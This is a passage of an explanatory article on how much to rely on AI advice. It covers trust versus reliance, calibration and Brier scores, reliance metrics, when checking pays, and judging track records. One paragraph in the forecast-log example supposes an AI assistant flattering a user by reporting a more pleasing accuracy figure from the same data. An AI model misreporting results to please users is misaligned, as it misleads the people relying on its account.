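# When to trust an AI's advice, including advice about your own beliefs

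## What it means to trust an advisor

An advisor is any person or system whose advice someone weighs before deciding what to believe or do. Doctors, accountants and well-informed friends have long been advisors. AI systems now are too, especially chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), a paper from Google, says millions of people use such systems as "thought partners" and guides, and cites early research in which the systems affected people's political beliefs and choice of words.

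People ask AI systems about the world, such as which mortgage costs less or whether two medicines are safe to take together. They also ask about themselves, such as whether their views are consistent or whether they tend to be overconfident. Philosophers, statisticians and engineers were working on versions of the question of how much weight to give such answers long before chatbots existed. They share a small vocabulary, though they do not always use it in the same way.

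### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the user's expectation that the advisor will serve them well under uncertainty. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar definition among the most cited in research on AI. Reliance is the behaviour of letting advice change what one believes or does. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities, including competence, that would make trust in the advisor correct. On most accounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, a trustworthy person must also be willing to do what others count on them to do, and perhaps willing for the right reasons.

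An example adapted from Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* shows how trust, reliance and trustworthiness differ. A lecturer has a class at noon, and a colleague promises to knock on her door five minutes before. Her trust is her expectation that he will knock, her reliance is working on without looking at the clock, and his trustworthiness is his good memory and habit of keeping promises. If her clock has stopped, she may have to rely on the knock while doubting that it will come. She may fully expect the knock and still set an alarm because today's class is an exam. And the colleague may be very dependable, but she may not trust him yet because she only met him yesterday.

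People can trust an advisor who is not trustworthy even when the stakes are high. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) describes the case of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they did not know she was unqualified. With AI, people may rely on a system more or less than their stated trust in it suggests. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people say they trust a system but do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural preprint in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisors than in human ones but shifted their judgements about as far in response to both. The preprint is a single study of moral advice and has not been peer reviewed, but it is reason enough not to infer what people do with advice from what they say about the advisor.

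The useful target for a user is appropriate reliance, which means following advice to the degree that their evidence and the stakes justify. Overreliance means following it more than that, and underreliance means following it less. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) traces both problems to the automation of the 1980s, when some users accepted computer advice that was plainly wrong and some operators contributed to accidents by disregarding information from control systems. The review also finds that researchers have never agreed on one definition of "appropriate trust" and often confuse it with appropriate reliance, which they have several ways of measuring.

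### The dispute over trusting machines

People can rely on machines, but it is less clear whether they can trust them. Suppose the lecturer's colleague has promised her nothing, but he walks past her door every day at five to twelve and she uses his footsteps as her signal to leave. If he stays at home one day, she will be disappointed but has no complaint against him. If he had promised to knock and forgotten, she could feel betrayed. Nguyen uses this case to explain the view of the philosopher Annette Baier, who held that the possibility of betrayal separates trust from reliance. She concluded that people can at most rely on objects such as alarm clocks, because objects cannot betray them. Most later philosophers also treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about whether that factor is goodwill, commitment, a moral motive or something else.

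Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, lists five components of trust between people: confidence that the other will do the thing, belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a view about their motive. In his account, AI systems can meet the first three but not the last two, because they have no emotional states and nobody can hold them responsible for what they do. AI does satisfy a "rational" account, on which trust is only a prediction about how someone will behave, but Ryan considers that reliance rather than trust. He also thinks that calling an AI system trustworthy draws responsibility away from the people who build and use it.

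Nguyen argues that we can trust things that are not agents. To trust something, in his sense, is to stop asking whether it will hold, as climbers do with a rope and most people do with the ground. Someone crossing a field full of gopher holes has to rely on the ground but tests each step, and so does not trust it. Nguyen presents this as one form of trust among others, and it describes what happens when a person stops checking an AI's answers. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust*, locate trust in a network of relations that includes the people around the machine, so trust never rests on the machine alone. Philosophers also disagree about whether trust in an opaque system can be justified. Baron holds that a sound record can justify trusting a system nobody can explain, while Fan holds that the lack of an explanation rules this out.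 Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, finds Baron's case stronger than Fan allows.

Ferrario (2025), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, published in the 2026 volume of *Minds and Machines*, makes a more radical proposal. He reverses the usual order and argues that reliance is the basic relation and trust is a quantity derived from it. People who rely on AI, he says, want outputs that are good enough for their purpose, want to spend no more effort than they need to, and want their reliance to rest on what the system can really do. Trust depends partly on that effort. In his example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 in X-rays. Like his colleagues, Bob accepts the system's correct readings and rejects its mistakes. But he also studies the documentation, interrupts other doctors for second opinions and gets an engineer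 to build him a special interface. He relies on the system as appropriately as his colleagues do, but trusts it less. On Ferrario's account, trust rises as the user monitors the system less or grows more confident of gaining from its success. Trustworthiness is then whatever capability gives people reason to rely on the system with a high level of trust.

On Ferrario's account, all reliance involves some trust, and the definition of trust doesn't include goodwill. He expects defenders of the older view to resist both claims. He also concedes that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically, and that it needs a better account of how users arrive at their confidence. Ryan could accept everything Ferrario says about Bob and reply that it describes well-managed reliance rather than trust. They would then disagree mostly about whether the word "trust" should keep its moral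 meaning, which matters when something goes wrong and people look for someone to blame. Tacca (2025), in *Can AI systems be trusted?*, still considers the question unresolved.

A user deciding whether to act on a piece of advice doesn't have to settle what to call their attitude toward the system. Whatever Ryan and Ferrario would call it, both leave room to ask whether the system is competent at the task. Trust in the plain sense of an expectation is enough for asking that question, and this sense also fits how people talk. In a preprint that Everett and colleagues discuss, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not at all natural to say "I trust the moon".

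### Putting numbers on confidence

Expectations come in degrees, and so does most advice worth having. Four measures make the degrees precise.

A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow should have a credence of 0.3 that it will stay dry, and should regard a ticket that pays £10 if it rains as worth about £7.

Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. If they make 50 predictions with 80% confidence and 40 come true, they are perfectly calibrated at that level. If only 30 come true, they were right 60% of the time, so they were overconfident.

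Good calibration alone can be of little use. Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. Anna forecasts a 50% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone choose a day to hang out washing. Ben forecasts 90% on 50 days and 10% on the other 50, and it rains on 45 of his 90% days and 5 of his 10% days. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts have better resolution, which is how well stated confidence distinguishes the cases that prove true from those that do not.

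The Brier score rewards both calibration and resolution. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better and 0 is perfect. Anna misses by 0.5 every day and scores 0.25. Ben misses by 0.1 on 90 days and by 0.9 on the other 10, so he scores (90 × 0.01 + 10 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so Ben's advantage comes entirely from resolution.

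"Calibrated" has two senses. Researchers who study people and automation often write of "calibrated trust", meaning that a person's trust corresponds to what the machine can do. Mehrotra and colleagues follow that usage, and Ferrario speaks of calibrated reliance in a similar sense. In statistics, calibration concerns only how well stated probabilities match outcomes. A chatbot is well calibrated in this second sense if the claims it gives an 80% probability turn out to be true 80% of the time, even if every user ignores it.

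### Advice about the world and advice about one's own beliefs

Suppose someone deciding whether to buy a flat asks an AI assistant whether prices will fall next year. The answer is advice about the world, and the person can check it against next year's prices. The assistant may also comment on the person's own thinking. These comments come in four kinds.

An AI may tell a user what they believe, for example that they seem to be assuming prices will fall. The user seems to be the better authority on that, so it is puzzling how an outsider could add anything. The AI may also tell them whether their beliefs are consistent. A user who gives a credence of 0.4 to a fall in prices, and 0.5 to a fall in both prices and rents, has made a mistake, because two things together cannot be more likely than either one alone. The user can confirm this with a quick calculation, but the calculation won't show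 which number to change. The AI may tell them how reliable they are, for example that their predictions about money come true less often than they expect. That requires a record of past predictions. Or it may tell them where a belief came from, perhaps a single newspaper column last spring. Claims about what caused a belief are often hard to check, and a belief with a poor source can still be true.

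An assistant could be right in all these remarks and know nothing about housing, or forecast house prices very well and be hopeless at judging the user. A good record with one sort of advice is therefore weak evidence about the other. The user also has to assess these remarks with the same judgement they call into question, which is less of a problem with advice about the world.

### A log of 200 forecasts

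One example involves most of these difficulties. A user has logged 200 forecasts, recording a probability for each and, later, the outcome. They assigned 90% to 60 of the forecasts, and 42 of those came true. They give the log to an AI assistant, which replies, "When you say 90%, you're right about 70% of the time."

The arithmetic is correct, since 42 out of 60 is 70%. The shortfall is sizable, because Anna's Brier score on those 60 forecasts is 0.25, exactly what she would have got by saying 50% every time. The remark is advice about how reliable she is, but it is much less clear what she should do with the number.

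Sixty forecasts may not be enough to tell overconfidence from a run of bad luck. The log may also mix subjects the user knows well with subjects they were guessing at, so "your 90%" could be an average of two quite different success rates. If the user thinks hard about the next forecast, looks at the evidence and again arrives at 90%, should they lower their confidence to 70%? Or can they stay at 90% because they have checked this time? They presumably felt they had checked the 18 that failed, too. If they do move to 70%, some of their other beliefs may no longer fit with it, and it is not obvious what should happen to those.

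The assistant needs some scrutiny too. It may have miscounted, or counted a vague forecast as a success. It may also tend to tell users what they want to hear, and might have given a more flattering number from the same log to a user who had complained of being too timid. The user probably doesn't know how often the assistant's own statements are right. If the assistant warns the user not to rely too heavily on its reading of the log, the user also has to decide how much to trust that warning.

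## Deciding how much reliance a decision calls for

Most researchers who measure appropriate reliance define it as following advice that turns out to be correct and rejecting advice that turns out to be incorrect. They call following incorrect advice overreliance and rejecting correct advice underreliance.

Suppose a freelancer is deciding which of 40 purchases she can deduct from her taxable income. For each one, she writes down her own answer, reads an AI assistant's answer, and then chooses a final one. Her accountant later checks all the answers. She and the AI were both right on 22 purchases, only the AI was right on 10, only she was right on 4, and both were wrong on 4. Her own initial answers were right on 26 purchases, and the AI's were right on 32.

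She and the AI disagreed on 14 purchases. She switched to the AI's answer on 8 of the 10 where it was right, and kept her own on only 1 of the 4 where she was right. Where they agreed, she kept her answer, which was right 22 times. Her final score was 22 + 8 + 1 = 31. The AI helped her, but she would have scored one more by copying it every time.

### Three ways to count

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and finds three views of it. Ten studies took the "traditional" view, which is based only on the advice and the final answer. Another ten took the "appropriateness" view, which also includes the user's first answer and excludes every case in which the user and the AI agreed from the start. Two took the "dominance" view, which includes every case and is based on whether the AI's influence did good or harm.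 The three views label the freelancer's decisions as follows.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Cases | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 22 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 8 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
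| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, she followed 30 of the AI's 32 correct answers and rejected 1 of its 8 incorrect ones. But she had already reached 22 of those 30 answers on her own, and she had made 4 of the 7 mistakes counted as "overreliance" before she saw any advice. The dominance view separates these cases, but under that view "overreliance" means any switch to the AI's answer, even one that corrects a mistake.

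*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced the appropriateness view to distinguish reliance from mere agreement, using two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often the user switched to the AI's answer when the user was wrong at first and the AI was right. The freelancer did so in 8 of 10 such cases, or 0.8. Relative self-reliance is how often the user kept their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. She did so in 1 of 4 such cases, or 0.25. Someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on both, though Schemmer and colleagues don't expect anyone to manage this in practice. Calculating either ratio requires a record of the user's first answers, which most people have only if they log their decisions.

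A user can score high on one ratio by always switching, which gives a relative AI reliance of 1 but a relative self-reliance of 0. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) therefore divides the rate at which people follow correct advice by the rate at which they follow incorrect advice. A result of 1 means that they follow both at the same rate. The freelancer followed the AI on 80% of the disagreements where it was right and 75% of those where it was wrong, which gives about 1.07, so she was barely telling good advice from bad. She scored 31, and she could have expected about 30.7 if she had chosen at random which three disagreements to hold firm on.

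The ratios don't establish how high is high enough. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate only if people do better with the AI than either would do alone. The freelancer, who scored 31, fails that test because the AI alone scored 32. But the test is too strict for some situations. They note that some AI errors are random, with no pattern a user could spot. If all of an AI's errors are random and it is better than the user on average, the user should follow it every time. The best the user can do is match the AI's score, which isn't enough to pass the test.

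### When good reliance ends badly

A user deciding whether to follow advice can't yet know whether it is correct. Suppose the freelancer asks about a tax rate, knows nothing about it herself, and has good reason to think the AI gets 95% of such questions right. She follows its answer, which turns out to be wrong, so by the outcome-based definition she overrelied. A second freelancer accepts a whole page of answers without reading the questions. By the same definition, his reliance was appropriate because the answers all happened to be right.

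*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance, which is judged by whether the AI's answer turned out to be right, from "strategy-graded" reliance, which is judged by how well the user and the AI could each be expected to do. Outcomes are a poor guide to whether someone was reasonable to accept one answer, but they are useful over many decisions, since a careless strategy will usually lead to worse results eventually.

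They can mislead over many decisions too. In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Those who saw only the verdict switched to it in about 30% of the cases where they had been wrong and the AI was right. They kept their own answer in about 72% of the cases where they had been right and the AI was wrong. A second group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI. This group switched to correct advice in about 39% of cases, a borderline significant difference, and kept their own correct answers about as often as the first group. Neither group did significantly better with the AI than alone.

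Schemmer and colleagues describe the 30% as severe underreliance. But they had selected 16 reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time, compared with about 86% of the time in general. On their own, the participants were right about 55% of the time. Each review was either genuine or fake, so when a participant and the AI disagreed, one of them was right, and slightly more often it was the participant. Anyone who couldn't tell when the AI was right would therefore have done best on those reviews by ignoring it. The participants didn't know this, because nobody had told them how accurate the AI was.

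*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) finds a contradiction in the outcome-based definition. When people with an AI do worse than the AI alone, they seem to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers often find that most of the mistakes came from accepting wrong advice, which is overreliance. The freelancer's record has the same problem. She would have done better by always following the AI, but she accepted three wrong answers and rejected only two right ones.

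### Comparing the user with a rational agent

Guo and colleagues propose comparing the user with an imaginary rational agent. For each decision, this agent sees the case, the user's first answer and the AI's answer. It also knows how often the user and the AI are each right in cases of that kind, and it chooses whichever answer is more likely to be correct.

Suppose the freelancer's 14 disagreements with the AI were of two kinds. Eight were about the tax rules, and the AI was right on all of them. Six were about what a purchase was for, which she knew and the AI had to guess, and she was right on 4 of those. The rational agent follows the AI on the rules and the freelancer on the purposes. It gets 8 + 4 = 12 of the disagreements right, plus the 22 cases she and the AI both got right, for a score of 34.

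The rational agent follows the AI in 8 of the 14 disagreements, or 57%, which Guo and colleagues call the appropriate level of reliance. The freelancer followed it in 11, or 79%, so she overrelied. But if nothing had distinguished the disagreements from one another, the rational agent would have followed the AI in all 14, and by the same measure she would have underrelied. Whether she relied too much or too little therefore depends on the information available for telling the disagreements apart, as well as on who turned out to be right.

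The framework also separates two reasons for a disappointing score. One is following the AI too often or too rarely. The other is following it in the wrong cases. To tell them apart, Guo and colleagues ask how the rational agent would score if it had to follow the AI exactly as often as the user did. With 11 disagreements to follow, it would take the AI's side on all 8 questions about rules and on 3 of the 6 about purposes. It could expect to get 8 + 1 right by following and 2 right by holding firm, for a total score of 33. The losses are then:

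- reliance loss = (34 − 33) / (34 − 32) = 0.5
- discrimination loss = (33 − 31) / (34 − 32) = 1

The baseline of 32 in both lines is the higher of the scores the freelancer and the AI get working alone. Dividing by the gap between 34 and 32 expresses each loss as a share of what she could have gained by combining the two sources well. She got three fewer decisions right than the rational agent. She lost one by following the AI too often and two by choosing badly which disagreements to follow it on, so telling her to trust it less would address only the smaller loss.

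The same thing happened in one of three published experiments that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. Bansal and colleagues gave people multiple-choice questions from a law-school admission test and an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had not helped further because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their scores very little. Accepting its answers on the wrong questions lowered them far more.

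In a second experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than people who saw it straight away, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So committing to an answer first may help people follow an AI about as often as they should without helping them choose when to follow it. In the third, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the rational agent gained little from their answers, so the experiment can't show much about whether people combine advice well.

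Someone can fall short of the rational agent without being unreasonable, because the agent is assumed to know the true error rates, which a real user has to estimate from a limited record. Guo and colleagues also have to estimate the agent's score from the same experimental data, and that estimate can be too high with rich material such as whole documents. Their framework covers only a choice between two answers, so it doesn't apply when someone estimates a cost at £100, the AI estimates £200, and the person settles on £150. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a measure for such cases called "weight of advice", which is how far people move towards the advice, here half the distance. It doesn't measure whether they should have moved that far. Raees and Papangelis note that much of what people ask generative AI to produce has no single correct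 answer to score it against.

Still, before acting, a user can ask, as the rational agent does, who is usually right about this sort of thing and whether anything makes this case an exception. If the AI is usually right and nothing sets this case apart, the best guess is to follow its advice, even when the user's own answer feels convincing.

### When a check is worth its cost

Users can often do something that the rational agent can't, which is to check. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check catches the error if there is one, L the loss that catching it would avoid, and c the cost of checking. Someone who follows the advice without checking has an expected loss of p × L. Someone who checks pays c and still faces p × (1 − d) × L from the errors that slip through. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

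p × d × L > c.

Suppose the AI gets 5% of a certain kind of question wrong, reading the official guidance would catch 80% of its errors, and an uncaught error would cost the freelancer £200. The check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × £200 = £8. If she values her time at £30 an hour, she should check if it takes less than 16 minutes, but she shouldn't pay an accountant £50 to do it. If an error would cost £5,000, the same check would be worth £200, and paying the accountant would be worthwhile.

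The chance of error should be estimated for the kind of case at hand. On her 40 purchases, the AI was wrong in 4 of the 14 cases where she disagreed with it, or 29%, and in 4 of the 26 where she agreed, or 15%. With £200 at stake and the same check, which catches 80% of errors, checking was worth about £46 after a disagreement and about £25 after an agreement. Disagreement is a good reason to check, but agreement doesn't rule out an error, since both answers can contain the same mistake.

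L also has to account for the cost of correcting an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which models a worker who hands tasks to an AI, includes the cost of redoing the work when a check finds an error. If correcting the mistake would cost the freelancer £40, catching it saves her only £160, and the check is worth £6.40. The rule also assumes that checking never leads her to reject a correct answer. If she misreads the guidance and rejects 2% of correct answers, at £200 each, she loses an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × £200 = £3.80 per check, nearly half the check's original value.

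A more thorough check also has to justify its extra cost. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI programs that check one another's work, and the reasoning carries over to people. Suppose a quick look costs £3 and catches 80% of errors, while a thorough check costs £9 and catches 95%. With a 5% chance of a £200 error, the thorough check is worth £9.50, slightly more than it costs. But it is worth only £1.50 more than the quick look and costs £6 more, so the quick look is the better choice. The model also allows for errors that checking the input can't prevent. If the freelancer often copies correct figures into the wrong box, checking the AI's figures helps her less than it seems to.

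Sometimes it is best to reject advice without checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) works out when to accept an answer, reject it, or pay for a check that settles whether it is right. Suppose such a check costs £5, accepting a wrong answer costs £200, and rejecting a right one costs £25. Accepting is cheapest when the answer has more than a 97.5% chance of being right, since the expected loss is then below £5. Rejecting is cheapest when that chance is below 20%. Between those thresholds, checking is cheapest. The thresholds are useful only to the extent that the user's estimate of that chance is well calibrated.

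There is little evidence on whether people follow such a rule when they check. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports a test on AI reviewers rather than people. Each reviewer checked an AI-written draft against a company's financial statement. Under its instructions, a full check took 27 minutes and a missed error counted as 600 minutes lost, so a full check was worthwhile whenever the chance of an error was above 27/600, or 4.5%. At a stated error rate of 5%, where checking everything was only slightly better than checking nothing, 54% of the reviewers checked every line. The reviewers also used partial checks too little, though this did little harm in that task.

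How much work a check takes depends heavily on the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), about AI in regulated firms, argues that AI is worth using where checking an answer takes much less work than producing it, as in copying details out of documents, but not where checking takes nearly as much work as deciding. Fok and Weld make a similar point about AI systems' explanations, using a maze as their example. If an AI says that there is a way through and draws it, anyone can check the answer by following the line. If it draws a path that runs into a wall, they know that the path is wrong but not whether another one exists.

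Fok and Weld listed 29 results from experiments in which an AI explained its advice. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened without the explanations. Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, knowing the results, so this is weaker evidence than a planned comparison would be. Still, it suggests that users benefit much less from an explanation of how the AI reached its answer than from something they can check.

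The rule also applies to advice about oneself. A user can spend a few minutes recounting the 60 forecasts made at 90% in the log of 200 forecasts, and would probably notice a miscount. Any check on where a belief came from is much less likely to expose a mistake, so even a quick one may be of little use.

Advice can still be risky to act on after a check that misses most errors. If acting on an AI's advice carries a 5% chance of losing £100,000, the expected loss is £5,000. A check that catches one error in ten is worth £500, because it lowers the expected loss to £4,500. Someone facing that remaining loss may do better to look for an option that would lose less if the AI is wrong.

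### Do people with AI beat the better of the two?

Having the final say would help if people could usually tell when to overrule an AI. The largest early test of this was a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

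The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one experiment, an AI spotted fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, people with 55%, and the two together with 69%. When the same researchers gave people an equally accurate AI for identifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with its help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust their own answer. That would explain both results, but they did not test it directly.

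Those experiments mostly used older systems built for a single task. The same three researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, covering 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35). The confidence intervals for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so stronger AI has not clearly made the shortfall worse, but there is no sign that it has eliminated it.

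The shortfall is based on only 171 results from 54 experiments, because most studies never measured how the AI did alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the shortfall to −0.20. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to appear well after the models they test, so its findings may not apply well to the newest systems. The results also vary so much between experiments that the average can't predict how any one person will do.

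The new analysis also found that working with the AI improved people's performance by a wide margin when the AI alone was better than people alone, but not when people were better. The 2024 analysis had found a clear gain in the second case. Someone who is better than the AI at a task therefore can't count on its advice to help. Someone who is clearly worse will probably gain from the advice, but may lose part of that gain by overruling it when it is right.

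Dividing a task between a person and an AI may help. In the 2026 analysis, the two did better together when they handled different parts, but this comparison was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments could explain the result. If the freelancer had left the tax rules to the AI and decided for herself what each purchase was for, she would have scored 34 on the 40 purchases.

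## Judging a system by its track record

To apply the rule for when to check an answer, a user has to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong. The best evidence is usually how often the system has been right before. Estimating from a count of past answers takes a little arithmetic and some assumptions that are easy to overlook.

### How far a record should move trust

Suppose the freelancer asks her AI assistant 50 more tax questions, and her accountant confirms that 47 answers are right. Dividing correct answers by total answers gives an estimated hit rate of 94%. But the same method would give 100% after a single correct answer, which is clearly too confident.

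A common remedy is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every hit rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely before the user sees any answers. After s correct answers out of n, the expected hit rate is (s + 1)/(n + 2), as if the user had already seen one right answer and one wrong one. One correct answer out of one gives an expected rate of 2/3, and the freelancer's 47 out of 50 give 48/52, or about 0.92.

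The same calculation gives a 95% chance that the AI's true hit rate lies between about 0.84 and 0.98, so it could be wrong as often as one time in six or as rarely as one time in 45. For a single decision, the average error rate, 4/52, is enough, because the value of a check rises in proportion to the chance of error. If £200 is at stake, a check that catches 80% of errors is worth 4/52 × 0.8 × £200, or about £12. The range matters more when she is deciding whether to collect more cases before relying on the AI for something bigger.

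If a system has answered n questions without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. This is because the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ, where e is the true error rate, and that chance falls to 5% when e is about 3/n. Fifty correct answers out of 50 are therefore consistent with an error rate of up to 6%, and it takes about 300 to bring the bound down to 1%. Even at the expected error rate after 50 correct answers, which is 1/52, the same check on a £5,000 question is worth £77, so the freelancer should still pay her accountant £50 to do it.

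These figures assume that each answer has the same chance of being wrong, independently of the others. But AI errors often share a cause. If the AI misunderstands one rule, it will probably fail every question that depends on that rule, so 50 such questions are closer to one trial than to 50.

The uniform prior also suits only someone who knows nothing else. The freelancer knows that the AI was right on 32 of the 40 purchases she asked about earlier. If she adds those to the 50 new answers, the expected hit rate drops to 80/92, or 0.87. She should add them only if answering her new questions is the same sort of task as deciding whether a purchase is deductible.

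### Which past tasks count

A reference class is the set of past cases that someone uses to judge a new one. Suppose 40 of the freelancer's 50 questions were routine, and the AI got them all right. The other 10 were about unusual arrangements, and it got 7 right. If her next question is routine, the expected hit rate is 41/42, or 0.98, and the £200 check is worth about £4. If it is about an unusual arrangement, the expected hit rate is 8/12, or 0.67, and the check is worth about £53. The overall figure of 0.92 is too low for routine questions and too high for unusual ones.

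The cases in a narrower class are more relevant, but there are fewer of them. With only 10 unusual questions, the 95% range for the AI's hit rate is 0.39 to 0.89. If two of those were about foreign income and the AI got both right, the range for questions about foreign income is 0.29 to 0.99, which is hardly informative.

There is no formula for choosing the right class of cases. Users can sensibly divide cases by features they can see before getting the answer and have some reason to think affect its difficulty, such as whether the rule changed recently or how long the documents are. Finding something the three wrong answers have in common and then setting them aside as a special case is less sensible, because three questions nearly always have something in common, and removing the wrong answers makes the record look better than it is.

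A track record can also be hard to establish. Worsnip's *Deference to Experts* describes an argument by the philosophers Elijah Millgram and Thi Nguyen that it takes an expert to identify a reliable expert. Checking whether someone has usually been right requires another way of knowing the truth, and a person who has one hardly needs the expert. The argument is weaker when the truth comes out later, as with forecasts, or when someone can check a sample. The freelancer can pay her accountant to check 50 of the AI's answers, then use the result to judge the next 500.

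She has to choose the 50 at random, though. The AI will seem worse than it is if she sends only the answers that look suspicious, and probably better than it is if she sends only the ones that are quick to check. She could easily count how often the AI agrees with her, but she would still need to know who was right.

### The three parts of a Brier score

If an AI attaches probabilities to its answers, its record can show more than a hit rate. To see what, group the forecasts by the probability stated. Let p be the probability stated in a group, o the share of that group that came true, and b the base rate, which is the share of all the forecasts that came true. Then:

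Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts. Despite the name, it measures calibration error, so lower is better.
- Resolution is the average of (o − b)². It is high when the groups turn out very differently from one another.
- Uncertainty is b × (1 − b). It depends only on the questions and is the same for every forecaster who answers them.

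Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, use a two-part version in which a single "refinement" score replaces uncertainty minus resolution. They point out that a forecaster can be badly calibrated and still sort the days perfectly. Carla, a third forecaster alongside Anna and Ben, is an example. All three gave a chance of rain for each of the same 100 days, and it rained on 50 of them. Carla said 75% on every day that turned out wet and 25% on every day that turned out dry.

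| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna (always 50%) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ben (90% or 10%) | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Carla (75% or 25%) | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

Carla has the best score even though she is the only one of the three with any calibration error. Her error is easy to fix, since anyone who has seen her record can read her 75% as "certain to rain". Foster and Hart prove that a user can make this sort of correction as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the share of earlier days with the same forecast on which it rained. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the calibration error, whatever the weather does. Nobody can do the same for Anna, because any number that replaces her 50% will be the same on wet days and dry ones.

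Anna is perfectly calibrated because she always states the base rate. Other forecasters can also improve their calibration scores by becoming less informative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* gives the example of someone whose confidence in rain is the same every day and matches how often it rains in a year. An AI that attached "92% sure" to every tax answer, and was right 92% of the time, would be no more helpful than Anna. The freelancer would know that about 8 answers in 100 were wrong, but not which ones to check.

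That AI's Brier score would be 0.92 × 0.08, or about 0.074, which is better than Ben's 0.09. Ben is a much more useful forecaster, but his score is worse because rain that falls on half of all days is harder to predict than whether an AI that is nearly always right will be right. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions. With only one forecaster, the natural comparison is with the score from always stating the base rate.

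### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Anna at least had to know how often it rains. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster can do without even that. By choosing forecasts partly at random, someone who knows nothing about the weather can become as well calibrated as they like, whatever the weather turns out to be. A later survey by the same pair, Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, gives a short proof of a slightly weaker version:

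1. Treat forecasting as a game against an imaginary opponent, Nature, who chooses the weather. The forecaster picks each forecast from a fixed list, such as 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. The forecaster wants the calibration error at the end to be small, and Nature wants it to be large.
2. Suppose Nature had to announce a plan in advance, perhaps one that included some coin tosses. The forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day under that plan and state the nearest number on the list. Over a long period, it would rain on roughly 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and similarly for the other numbers. Whatever plan Nature announced, the calibration error would be small.
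3. The minimax theorem, a basic result in game theory, covers finite games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. If a player can keep their expected loss low against every plan the opponent might announce, they also have a single randomised strategy that keeps it equally low when the opponent announces nothing.
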